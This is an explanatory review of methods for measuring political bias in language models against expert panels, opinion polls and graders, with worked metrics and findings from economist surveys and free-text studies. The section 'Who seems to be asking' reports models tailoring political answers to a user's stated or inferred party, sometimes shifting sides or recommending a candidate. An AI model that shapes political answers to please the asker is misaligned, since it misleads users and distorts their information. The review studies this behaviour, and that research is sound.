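# Measuring language model bias against human expert judgements on contested topics

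## What is compared when a model's bias is measured against experts

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Developers usually train a model first on a vast quantity of books, websites, social media posts and news reports, then adjust it with feedback from annotators, who mark its outputs as good or bad. Either stage can push a model towards one side in politics. According to Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023), an article for general readers, the opinions of the annotators, and even those of the companies that hire them, can end up in the finished model.

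Bias matters because people now ask language models political questions. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which conversations with a model changed people's political attitudes, even when nobody intended to persuade them. In July 2025 the White House began to require "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors, and AI companies have tuned their models using their own neutrality tests. Researchers, companies and journalists have devised many such tests, some of which use human experts as the standard.

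A contested topic is a question on which informed people disagree because the evidence is unsettled, their values differ, or both. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, makes the same division in the constitution it wrote for its models, where it asks them to represent several perspectives when "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking. Bias is a systematic departure in one direction from a stated reference standard, which is whatever the model is compared with, such as an expert panel, a published finding, a party's position or public approval. The direction of the departure is called the lean, such as left or right, or for or against a policy. A model that misses the standard as often one way as the other is inaccurate but not biased. The same answer can show bias relative to one standard and none relative to another. For example, a model that puts the job losses from a minimum wage near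 zero might agree with a panel of economists and contradict a party's manifesto.

### Disputes of fact and disputes of value

Whether a minimum wage cuts jobs is a question of fact. Economists disagree about it because the effect is hard to separate from everything else that happens to a labour market in the same year. An expert can weigh the studies, estimate a range for the effect and say how confident they are in it. When most of a well-chosen panel agrees on an answer, that is evidence the answer is right, though panels have been wrong before.

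Whether abortion should be legal is mostly a dispute about values. A physician knows the complication rates, a lawyer knows what the statutes permit, and a philosopher can show which premises an argument needs, but none of them has special authority over how to weigh the claims of a fetus against those of a pregnant woman. If 80% of a panel favours legal abortion, that shows only what the panel thinks. Experts can still judge whether an answer gets the law right and puts each side's case as that side's best advocates would. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about law, where two opposing answers can both be of high quality if each meets the standards of the discipline.

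Many questions mix fact and values. Stray and colleagues class "do you favor carbon taxes?" as a question of values and "is climate change occurring?" as one of fact, but an economist who answers the tax question will also draw on estimates of how far emissions would fall and who would pay. Expert surveys contain many such mixed questions. Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, describe the consensus of economists as a blend of empirical evidence, theoretical priors and normative judgement. When a model and an expert panel disagree on a mixed question, the cause may be a different reading of the evidence or different values, and their selected answers alone don't show which.

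### Three comparisons

The cheapest way to compare a model with experts is to give it a questionnaire that experts have already answered. Gürdal and Torul put 885 economic propositions to 15 models, all taken from the standing panels of the Clark Center, which has polled leading academic economists since 2011. Each model had to choose one of five answers, from "Strongly Agree" to "Strongly Disagree", and the researchers compared its choice with the panel's most common answer.

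This design measures how closely a model's answers resemble the panel's. It cannot show that a model is less biased than the panel, because the panel is the reference standard and so has zero bias by construction. If a model's answers average 0.3 points to the left of the panel's on a five-point scale, the result is the same whether the model leans left or the panel leans right and the model is on target. A high score is also ambiguous. The individual economists in Gürdal and Torul's data gave the modal answer 52.4% of the time, and 13 of the 15 models gave it more often. Those models are closer to the centre of the profession than its typical member is, but that does not make them fairer or more correct. Gürdal and Torul warn that where only 40% of a panel picks "Agree", scoring against the modal answer conflates agreement with the dominant view and correctness.

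Experts can also grade what the model writes. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind from Forum AI, an organisation that builds expert-guided evaluations. Senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and government leaders wrote editorial standards for answers about the news, covering source quality, factual accuracy and neutrality. Subject specialists then graded answers from several companies' models against the standards, and the researchers used these grades to calibrate an automated judge, a language model that grades other models.

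Grading can catch things that a questionnaire misses, such as loaded wording or a one-sided choice of sources, but its results depend on the rules the graders follow. The NewsBench fact-checkers mark a claim false only when clear evidence contradicts it, and mark it true in cases of ambiguity or legitimate disagreement. Under that rule, "minimum wages cost jobs" and "minimum wages do not cost jobs" could both pass, so a model could assert one of them every time and still get a perfect accuracy score. Only the neutrality grade could show that lean. A larger gap is that the specialists did not grade journalists' answers to the same questions, so there is no human score to compare with the model's.

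To find out whether a model is less biased than experts, researchers need to score both. In the direct test, experts and a model answer the same questions, and the same graders score all the answers with the names removed. Any leniency or political preference among the graders then affects both sets of answers, and neither the model nor the experts who wrote answers serve as the standard. The graders' own lean remains a problem, because graders who are all on the left may mistake a left-leaning answer for a neutral one. Graders also need to know which meaning of "less biased" they are scoring, since it can mean several things, including closer to the evidence or more acceptable to both sides.

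Salinas and colleagues came close to this design. Sixteen professors of contract law and two models answered questions that students typically ask, and the professors then judged 2,918 anonymous pairs of answers. They preferred the model's answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time. This is strong evidence about quality but little evidence about bias, because the professors were choosing the answer they would rather give a student, and a professor can prefer an answer because it is fuller or better organised.

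In two other studies, the same judges assessed human and machine writing, though the human writers were not experts. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, had small groups of British participants discuss divisive policy questions. A model and a participant trained as a mediator each wrote a statement meant to win the whole group's agreement. The groups preferred the model's statement 56% of the time. The 155 outside raters who compared the two kinds of statement found the model's clearer and more informative, but they found no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions, whether they included the minority view or whether they were polarising.

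Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their model's notes on the social media platform X, where volunteers attach short, sourced notes to misleading posts and other users rate the notes. Left-wing, centrist and right-wing raters all gave more "helpful" ratings to the model's notes than to the volunteers', and the tags they chose suggest that they found the model's notes less opinionated or biased. X labels AI-written notes, so the raters knew which notes came from a model.

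Knowing that a model wrote a text can change how people grade it. In the experiment reported in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, people preferred a model's advice in 53.7% of moral dilemmas when the researchers hid its source and in 47% when they disclosed it. If raters on X have the same aversion, Li and Bakker's figures understate the appeal of the model's notes. Other raters might trust a machine more than a stranger with a political motive, in which case the figures would overstate it. Blind grading prevents both errors because raters don't know the source.

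### Measuring the distance and its direction

Three simple statistics describe the gap between a model's answers and a panel's answers to the same questions. Each answer gets a number from 1 to 5, with lower numbers always further left. The direction of the numbering therefore depends on the question, because "Strongly Agree" is the leftmost answer on raising the minimum wage but the rightmost on cutting the top rate of tax. In the statistics, *m* is the model's answer to a question, *e* is the panel's modal answer, and *n* is the number of questions.

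- Exact match is the share of questions on which *m* = *e*.
- Mean absolute distance is the sum of |*m* − *e*| over all questions, divided by *n*. It counts the size of each miss and ignores its direction.
- Mean signed distance is the sum of (*m* − *e*), divided by *n*. Misses to the left count as negative and misses to the right as positive, so misses in opposite directions cancel.

In an invented case with ten questions, Model A and Model B each give the panel's answer on six and miss by one point on the other four. Model A misses twice to the left and twice to the right, while Model B misses to the left all four times.

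| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Mean absolute distance | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mean signed distance | 0 | −0.4 |

The two models have the same match rate, but only Model B is biased relative to this panel. Match rates alone therefore can't show whether a model is biased, so it helps to report the signed difference as well. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of model bias about international conflicts, does this when it compares two automated judges with two human annotators. It reports exact agreement, agreement within one point, the mean difference, and a chance-corrected measure that discounts matches expected by luck.

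The average signed distance can be zero even when a model sits well to the left of the panel on guns and equally far to the right on taxes, so the figure needs to be broken down by topic. It can also mislead when the sample is small. If a model with no lean differs from the panel by one point on four questions, and each difference is as likely to fall left as right, all four will fall on the same side one time in eight. Model B's −0.4 would be weak evidence of a lean if it came from ten questions, but strong evidence if it came from several hundred.

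### Why experts, and not the public

Earlier work took its reference standard from opinion polls. The best-known example is OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center surveys. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced the dataset and used it to compare the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all long since superseded, with those of the American public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65.

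The comparison used the probability that the model assigned to each option, rather than a single answer per question, and set this distribution against the distribution of people's answers. The distance between the two is the smallest total movement of probability that turns one into the other, where each movement counts as the amount of probability moved times the number of steps it moves along the scale. Dividing this distance by the largest possible distance and subtracting the result from 1 gives an alignment score between 0 and 1. Suppose everyone in a survey answers "a great deal" on a four-step scale. A model that puts all its probability on the neighbouring option, "a fair amount", is one step away out of a possible three and scores 0.67, while a model that puts it all on "not at all" scores 0.

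Santurkar and colleagues used the score in three measures. Representativeness is the model's average alignment with the public, or with one group, when the prompt contains only the question. Steerability is its alignment with a group when prompted to answer as a member of that group. Consistency is the share of topics on which the group closest to the model is also the one closest to it overall.

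On representativeness, all 60 groups were closer to the general public than any of the nine models. The alignment score has no sign, so a model's lean shows only when its scores with different groups are compared. OpenAI's davinci, trained on internet text without human feedback, scored 0.774 with liberals and 0.773 with conservatives. The later text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback, scored lower with both groups, at 0.721 and 0.683, and the drop was larger for conservatives. The scores fell partly because text-davinci-003 usually put more than 99% of its probability on one option, whereas real groups are divided. Steering models towards a group brought most of them somewhat closer to it, but the gaps between groups remained. Consistency ranged from 0.39 to 0.62, and even the generally liberal models were closer to conservatives on topics such as religion.

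Matching public opinion is different from being neutral. The public can be wrong about facts. Its opinions also vary by country and decade, so a model fitted to American polls from one year would show a lean almost anywhere else. On a question that splits people 60 to 40, a model that reproduced the split would give six users in ten the majority's view and four the minority's, and none would get a balanced answer. For similar reasons, Santurkar and colleagues presented OpinionQA as a probe and cautioned that exactly matching American opinion may not be desirable. Stray and colleagues add that nobody has argued that either the spread of public opinion or the zero point of a political quiz is neutral.

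Wilde and colleagues argue for using experts because polls and crowd ratings are not a validated standard for the quality of an answer about the news, and quizzes such as the Political Compass Test are not validated for that purpose either. Journalists and intelligence analysts work to shared rules about sourcing, verification and framing, and graders can check an answer against a rule even if they dislike its politics. The argument is persuasive for sourcing and accuracy but weaker for neutrality, because the rules contain judgements that informed people could make differently. The NewsBench standards, for example, list Al Jazeera among outlets under state control but exempt the BBC and Deutsche Welle as editorially independent. Wilde and colleagues therefore recruit panels from a range of professional and intellectual backgrounds, because people would lose confidence in the test if the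 experts seemed to speak for one side.

Changing the reference standard does not change how the model's views are measured. Gürdal and Torul asked models to pick from a short list of options, as Santurkar and colleagues had done with OpinionQA. Gürdal and Torul also used one fixed prompt, so they could not tell how much a different wording would have changed the answers. Santurkar and colleagues left open whether a lean that appears in multiple choice also appears when a model writes freely in conversation.

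## Whether a model has one position to measure

Comparing a model with an expert panel assumes that the model has a position to compare. A person who opposes a wealth tax will usually still oppose it when a pollster rewords the question or asks it in another language. Researchers have tested whether this holds for language models by asking the same question with different wording, answer formats, languages and information about the user. Each of these can change the answers, in some cases enough to move a model from one side of the political centre to the other. On some issues, though, a model's answers favour the same side under almost any wording.

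### Political quizzes and free text

Many early studies used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". It offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option, and converts the responses into a position on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues gave the quiz to ten models. When the models weren't told to choose an option, every one of them failed to pick one on at least about a quarter of the propositions, and several never picked one. In a sample of 100 such replies, 63 argued both sides and six were refusals. Ten of the 12 earlier studies that used the quiz had avoided this problem by telling the model to choose.

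Röttger and colleagues then forced two models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, to choose an answer, and changed a few words in the question that introduced each proposition. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis when asked how it "perceives" the propositions and −3.2, further left, when told to "state" its opinion. Differences of this kind were larger than the distance between the quiz website's 2020 placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions across ten wordings.

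When the same two models had to take a clear stance in free text, such as a blog post, their usual answer changed from "agree" to "disagree" on about one proposition in three. It never changed the other way, which suggests that the multiple-choice format encouraged agreement.

In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) attribute some of the instability to the quiz. Its makers have published little about how they developed or tested it, and some propositions are loaded or irrelevant, including one about astrology. The researchers added items from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades, bringing the total to 89 statements. They worded each statement in three ways (the original, a paraphrase and a version expressing the opposite view) and put each of ten instructions before each version, which made 30 prompts per statement. Eleven models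 answered every prompt three times.

The score separates a political lean from a habit of agreeing. For the left-wing statements, *L* is the share of answers that agree minus the share that disagree, and *R* is the same figure for the right-wing statements. The score is (*R* − *L*) / 2, which runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A model that agrees with everything has *L* = *R* = 1 and scores 0. A model that agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and 40% of right-wing ones, and disagrees with the rest, has *L* = 0.4 and *R* = −0.2 and scores −0.3.

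Models tuned to follow instructions mostly leaned left on this score, while GPT-4 was near the centre and no model was clearly on the right. The Political Compass Test exaggerated the lean of some models, GPT-3.5 most of all, partly because of how it framed the issues. GPT-3.5 agreed with the test's statement that people who refuse work should not expect society's support, but it also agreed with the World Values Survey item that government should do more to provide for everyone. The wording of the instruction also affected scores, especially for models without instruction tuning. One Llama model scored moderately left after "Give your opinion on the provided statement" and far to the right after "Please respond to the provided statement".

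Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, counted 36 propositions in the quiz where agreement is the right-wing answer and 20 where it is the left-wing one. A habit of agreeing would therefore push a model's score to the right, so it cannot explain why models score on the left.

Defenders of the quiz value it for comparing models. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a consistent and tractable basis for large-scale comparison, even though it leaves out much of what a model would write in free text. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, cites a study by Sakhawat and colleagues in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in scores and the phrasing less than 2%. If so, one quiz can rank models reliably even when their exact scores change.

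The ranking may still change with a different test. Faulborn and colleagues tested their models with two sets of statements, and the resulting rankings agreed only moderately. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), one of three models was the most biased on closed questions and the least biased in free text. Barmettler found that leading models agreed most with left-wing parties on a Swiss voter questionnaire but mostly with centrist parties on 48 real referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its direction on the referendums, although a sample of eight models could be too small to detect a moderate correlation.

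*The Neutral Mask* (2026) takes the criticism further and argues that the left lean may be an artefact of forced choice. When a model completed open-ended sentences, it tended to list several perspectives without taking a side. If forced choice were the whole explanation, the lean should also disappear when models do ordinary writing tasks.

### IssueBench

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026), in *IssueBench*, tested models on such tasks, using requests that real users had made. They built and ran the test in five steps:

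1. They collected 1.77 million opening messages from five sets of chatbot conversations and filtered them down to about 32,000 English messages on political matters.
2. They grouped these messages by subject and drew out 212 issues, such as "the legalization of marijuana". Each issue has a neutral framing, a positive one (the issue "being a good idea") and a negative one (the issue "being a bad idea").
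3. Annotators took users' requests for help with writing and replaced the subject with a blank, leaving spelling mistakes in place. This produced 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about" followed by the blank.
4. Combining every issue, framing and template gave 2.49 million prompts. The experiments used 1,000 of the templates, or 636,000 prompts.
5. An automated classifier labelled each response as only positive, mostly positive, neutral, mostly negative, only negative or a refusal. Checked against human labels, it sometimes confused "only" with "mostly" but almost never confused positive with negative.

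A model has a default stance on an issue if at least half of its responses to the neutral framing get the same label. Each of the ten models had one on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212 issues. It was neutral on 69 of these and took a side on 111. Few people would object to some of these stances, because 25 of the issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies. But GPT-4o-mini also consistently favoured gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, which divide Americans, while staying neutral on the ethics of abortion.

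The threshold is lenient, since up to half the responses can carry other labels. Responses to the prompts with slanted framings give further evidence that the stances are real. Models usually wrote for or against an issue when the prompt called for it, but the more consistently they favoured an issue by default, the less often they wrote a wholly negative text about it on request (correlation −0.58). GPT-4o-mini also often added unrequested points for the other side.

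To find the political direction of these stances, Röttger and colleagues matched 20 issues to votes on iSideWith, a website where Americans record their political views. For both voters and model responses, they subtracted the share against each issue from the share in favour, which gives a figure between −1 and 1. On average, the models were 0.27 away from Democratic voters and 0.77 from Republican voters. On the death penalty, Democrats were almost evenly split (−0.04), while the models were clearly opposed (about −0.5).

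These figures are a rough guide because the website's users are volunteers and the 20 issues are not a representative set. They still show a left lean in free text when models were not forced to take a side, so forced choice cannot fully explain the lean. Röttger and colleagues collected the responses in November 2024 and July 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

### Who seems to be asking

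Language models tend to be sycophantic, fitting their answers to the user's views. Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether this affects measurements of political lean. In April 2026 they gave six models 1,540 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, and every model answered more like Democrats than like Republicans on most of them. They then repeated the 500 questions that divide the parties most, changing only the sentence before each question.

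| Who is asking | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats (range across six models) |
|---|---|
| Nobody stated | 70–77% |
| A university researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of each model's figure above |
| "A progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |
| "A conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

On the study's distance measure, the Republican sentence moved the models about eight times as far as the Democratic one. Some of this is because a model that already sides with Democrats on three questions in four has little room to move left. Törnberg and Schimmel also argue that models treat an unidentified asker as someone who wants a left-wing answer. When told to guess which option the asker wanted to hear, the models named the one Democrats favour 75% of the time when no identity was stated, 87% when the asker was identified as progressive and 19% when the asker was identified as conservative.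 In a separate test, 94% of replies described the likely asker as a researcher, pollster or academic.

The experiment is strong evidence that a stated identity changes the answers, but weaker evidence that the default left lean is sycophancy. Törnberg and Schimmel also introduced the asker as a retiree or an "ordinary American" filling in a survey, and the answers moved right by less than a tenth as much as they did for the conservative Republican. If the lean came mainly from tailoring answers to an assumed academic asker, these introductions should have reduced it much more.

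The models may also have taken "as a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to write like a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right, which they would not expect if the models were only following instructions. But the same pattern would appear if every model obeyed and ended up in roughly the same conservative position, because those that started further left had further to move.

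*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separated a user's identity from the user's stated opinion. Thirteen models commented on short invented news items. In one condition the prompt described the user as one of nine types of American voter, and in another the user argued for one side without revealing any identity. Automated judges scored each comment from −10 (left) to 10 (right).

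Identity labels moved Kimi K2.5 most, with a gap of 15.8 between its largest shifts to the right and to the left, but it moved away from a stated opinion. Llama 3.3 responded more to opinion (a gap of 10.3) than to identity (4.6). Across the 13 models, those that responded more to identity tended to respond less to opinion, so testing only one kind of cue can miss a model's sensitivity to the other. The judges' scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.63), so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

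Fu and colleagues gave five models political personas of their own, such as a conservative one. The persona changed a model's starting position but had almost no effect on how far a user could move it.

Most people do not state their party before asking a question, but a chatbot may have stored hints about it from earlier conversations. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a field audit by Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project, measured how this stored memory affected answers in the last days before the 2026 midterm elections. In five states with competitive Senate races, 160 ChatGPT users asked questions about candidates, policies and voting from their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two automated judges rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to 3 (favours the Republican side) without being shown the memory setting.

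ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary somewhat even when the memory setting is the same, so the researchers subtracted this variation. Turning memory on added a difference of 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. The answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.08 points by the same conversion. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on.

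Some individual answers changed much more. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off, but with memory on got one that recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. The average effect is still small, and the researchers describe their analysis as preliminary. The comparison may also understate total personalisation, because a chatbot often has access to a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. Although the two experiments used different scales, declaring a party before a multiple-choice question appears to have a far larger effect than ordinary use of memory.

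### The language of the question

Switzerland publishes official referendum texts in four national languages, so Barmettler could ask models to vote on the same proposals without translating them himself. GPT-5.4 voted consistently across the languages 98% of the time, but one Mistral model did so only 50% of the time.

*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) used IssueBench templates to compare models' responses in English and Chinese. Two American and two Chinese models wrote on 30 issues concerning the United States and 30 concerning China. On the Chinese issues, the share of wholly positive responses from China's DeepSeek-V3 rose from 10.9% in English to 30.2% in Chinese. For Meta's Llama 3.3, it rose from 7.0% to 16.7%. The change on American issues was less uniform. DeepSeek-V3 wrote critical responses more often in Chinese than in English, while GPT-4o-mini wrote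 them slightly less often. Overall, switching language changed the mix of stances a little more than switching between American and Chinese models did.

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras et al., 2026) reports a larger experiment, covering 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics. For every combination, the model wrote ten passages for one side, ten against it and ten in response to neutral requests. The researchers built a scale from the model's arguments against to its arguments for, and placed the neutral passages on it. The average position of these passages is the model's "neutral point" for that topic in that language. Because each scale comes from the model's own arguments, the results show whether this point moves but not whether the model leans left or right.

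Differences in wording among the ten neutral requests for the same combination of language, topic and model accounted for 88% of the variation, and this share hardly changed when the researchers removed randomness from the models' text generation. Of the remaining 12%, language accounted for 62%, topic for 26% and the choice of model for 12%. Almost all of the language effect depended on the topic, so no single correction for, say, Thai or Arabic would remove it. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which tested eight models in 14 languages with political questionnaires, also found language to be one of the largest outside influences on a model's score.

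Translation may explain part of the language effect, because every model received the same translated phrases. Swapping near-synonyms such as "about" and "regarding" within one language moved the neutral point by 0.163 units, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model. A second, independent translation would show how much of the effect comes from the language itself.

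### What an expert comparison should fix, vary and report

A survey of experts normally uses one wording and one list of answers. Giving the model the same version allows the closest comparison, and adding variations shows how stable the result is. If a model is 0.3 points to the left of a panel on the original wording but to its right on equally fair wordings, the original result is weak evidence of a lean.

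Researchers learn more from varying the wording of a prompt than from repeating it unchanged. When Törnberg and Schimmel repeated their main questions, the models usually chose the same option each time. Amayuelas and colleagues used ten wordings for each combination of language and topic, and their results across the whole set were reliable, with a correlation of 0.93 between two halves of the data. For a single model on one topic in one language, the correlation was only 0.40, so researchers need more wordings or more questions to support a claim such as "this model is to the left of economists on trade."

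When a model answers in free text, researchers must also either classify the text's stance or infer the model's opinion from the reasons it writes. They also need to count refusals. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to vote on 98% of the Swiss referendums in the main condition, and Barmettler left it out of the analysis. If a model refuses only some questions and researchers drop those from the average without saying so, the model could look more or less partisan than it is.

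| Feature | Fix | Vary | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The panel's original text | Paraphrases and reversed statements, checked by an expert | Average signed distance from the panel and its range across wordings |
| Answer format | The panel's list of answers | Free text on the same questions | Neutral answers, refusals and changes of side |
| Language | The panel's language | Other languages in which people use the model | Results by language and topic |
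| Persona and memory | No stated identity, no assigned persona, memory off | Matched left-wing and right-wing users | The shift for each kind of user |
| Repetitions | Settings that control randomness | Several runs of each prompt | Variation between runs, separately from variation between wordings |
| Model version | One named version for the main test | Newer versions, and the consumer product as well as direct access | Version, date and any system instructions |

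## Models and surveys of economists

Language models are easy to compare with experts in economics because many economists' opinions are already public. Gürdal and Torul used these opinions in *Silicon Experts* and found that models voted with market-oriented economists slightly more often than with interventionist ones. A study that compared models with published research found the opposite tilt. The two results conflict less than they appear to, partly because the tilt in the votes is mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

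### The panel

The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business set up the first of the Clark Center's panels. *Views among Economists* (Gordon and Dahl, 2013) describes how it works. The organisers chose equal numbers of members from seven top American departments and included women and men, several age groups and people of different political persuasions. Members usually see a draft of each statement and can point out vague wording. They then choose one of five levels of agreement, or give no opinion, and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The organisers publish each member's answer by name. The Clark Center now also has European and finance panels.

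Neither the panel's members nor the statements put to them were sampled at random. Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy (2016), in *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession*, note that many statements illustrate textbook economics, such as the benefits of free trade, and that the survey seems partly designed to showcase consensus. A model that has learned textbook economics can match the panel on these statements without having to handle any question that economists still dispute.

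### Match rates and the missing "Strongly Agree"

Gürdal and Torul collected 45,983 responses by 179 economists to 885 propositions, from polls published between November 2011 and January 2026. The economists abstained or had no opinion in 17.9% of the responses. The researchers tested 15 models, one older and two newer from each of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. Their prompt began "You are an expert academic economist", and they asked the model to choose one of five answers, give its reasons in one or two sentences and state its confidence from 1 to 10. They turned off randomness in the models' text generation and recorded one answer per question.

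Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash gave the panel's modal answer most often, on 64.6% of the propositions, followed by GPT-5.2 on 63.6%. xAI's Grok 4.1 gave it least often, on 45.2%. Individual economists gave it 52.4% of the time. Most of the models' misses were small. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked seventh on exact matches (58.9%) but came within one step of the modal answer 96.6% of the time, more often than any other model.

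The models used the answer scale differently from the economists. Gürdal and Torul count abstentions in the economists' percentages, which puts "Strongly Agree" at 13.1%. The models had no option to abstain, so the table below leaves abstentions out.

| Answer | Economists who gave a view | Average of the 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Agree | 16.0% | 0.1% |
| Agree | 40.6% | 59.9% |
| Uncertain | 25.6% | 12.5% |
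| Disagree | 14.1% | 24.8% |
| Strongly Disagree | 3.8% | 2.7% |

When "Strongly Agree" was the panel's modal answer, almost every model was bound to miss it. Avoiding that answer could also create a false appearance of political lean. If the panel strongly agrees with a left-wing proposition and the model merely agrees, the model appears to be one point to the right of the panel. Such errors cancel out only if the panel strongly supports about as many right-wing propositions as left-wing ones.

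The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "Uncertain" about a third of the time, while Grok 4.1 gave that answer less than 1% of the time and disagreed or strongly disagreed with about 51% of the propositions.

Gürdal and Torul also used keywords to separate 134 propositions about what should happen from 751 about matters of fact. Every model matched the panel less often on the "should" propositions, by 2.7 to 15.6 percentage points. A match rate for the whole list therefore mostly measures agreement about facts and is less informative about disputes over values.

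### Why errors grow where economists disagree

The models' match rates fell on polls published after 2019, which contained more of the contested questions that the models had trouble with. Gürdal and Torul measured how far the models' answers were from the modal answer on each proposition, and compared this error with the poll's date and the spread of the economists' votes. The error rose by 0.43 points for each one-point increase in the standard deviation of the votes, and by a further 0.08 for every extra 10 percentage points of economists answering "Uncertain". After they controlled for this disagreement, the effect of the date shrank by about 74% and was no longer statistically significant.

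Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because individual economists also match the modal answer less often when the panel splits. If 80% of a panel chooses "Agree", an economist picked at random from it gives the modal answer 80% of the time, but this falls to 40% if "Agree" is still the modal answer and only 40% choose it. The regression does not show whether the models' match rate falls faster than an economist's would, so it does not establish that models are especially weak on contested questions.

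Memorization may account for some of the matches, since the panel's results are online and may be in the models' training data. Gürdal and Torul tested this by looking for a jump in error on polls published just after a model's training data ended. Error rose by 0.21 points at that date for Gemini 1.5 Pro but did not change significantly for Claude 3 Haiku. Both models are old, so the test does not show how much newer ones rely on memorization.

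### How alike the models' answers are

Two models gave the same answer to a proposition 69.4% of the time on average, while two economists did so 39.1% of the time. Models from the same company agreed only slightly more often (70.8%) than models from different companies (69.2%). On the most contested third of the propositions, agreement fell to 61.0% for models and 31.2% for economists.

Some of this gap comes from the models' narrow use of the scale. Two models answering independently, each following the average distribution in the table above, would still agree on about 44% of propositions, compared with about 28% for two economists. After correcting for chance, the models still agree with each other much more than the economists do, at roughly 0.46 against 0.16, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

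Lin, Sun and Yan (2025), in *Simulating Macroeconomic Expectations using LLM Agents*, simulated a survey of households and experts about inflation and unemployment. They gave thousands of simulated people individual characteristics and prior expectations, but the simulated answers still varied less than those of the human participants.

Because the models are so alike, a finding that holds for 13 of 15 models is much weaker evidence than 13 independent results. Asking several companies' models about a contested policy is also a poor substitute for asking several economists.

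### Inferring an opinion from written reasons

Gürdal and Torul suspected that the multiple-choice votes understated the strength of the models' opinions, so they also estimated each model's position from its written reasons. The method, semantic similarity rating, comes from Maier, Aslak and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*. They asked models to play shoppers and rate products from 1 to 5, and found that the models usually answered 3 and almost never 1 or 5.

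In Gürdal and Torul's version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first wrote five reference statements for each proposition, one typical justification for each of the five answers. A separate program then turned the reference statements and the tested model's reasons into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The more alike two texts are in meaning, the closer their similarity score is to 1. If *s*ₖ is the similarity between the model's reasons and reference statement *k*, the probability given to answer *k* is

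*p*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ / 0.01) / [exp(*s*₁ / 0.01) + exp(*s*₂ / 0.01) + … + exp(*s*₅ / 0.01)]

and the inferred vote is the average of the five answers weighted by these probabilities:

inferred vote = 1*p*₁ + 2*p*₂ + 3*p*₃ + 4*p*₄ + 5*p*₅

A score of 1 means "Strongly Disagree" and 5 means "Strongly Agree". Suppose the similarities, from 1 to 5, are 0.60, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 and 0.65. The formula gives "Agree" a probability of 70% and "Strongly Agree" 26%, and the other three answers share the rest. The inferred vote is 4.2. Dividing by 0.01 magnifies small differences, so an answer whose similarity is 0.01 higher than another's is 2.7 times as probable.

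The method gave "Strongly Agree" an average probability of 22.3%, although the models almost never voted for it. Gürdal and Torul conclude that the models' reasons contain strong convictions that don't show in their votes, probably because training with human feedback rewards neutral-sounding answers.

Measurement error could produce the same result. The average probabilities for the five answers ranged from 13.9% to 24.2%, and a method that could not distinguish the answers would give each about 20%. The inferred votes differed from the models' actual votes by 0.63 to 0.86 points on average. They matched the panel's most common answer only 28.5% to 38.3% of the time, far less often than the actual votes did. A good check would be to apply the method to reasons written by economists whose votes are known.

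Maier and colleagues tested their method against 57 product surveys with 9,300 responses from real shoppers. It matched the spread of human answers much more closely than direct ratings did, and it ranked products about 90% as well as the noise in the human data allowed. They averaged over six sets of reference statements, which reduces the influence of any one wording. When they left out the description of the shopper, the spread of answers looked even more realistic, but the ranking of products became much worse. A realistic spread is therefore weak evidence that the method has measured opinions correctly.

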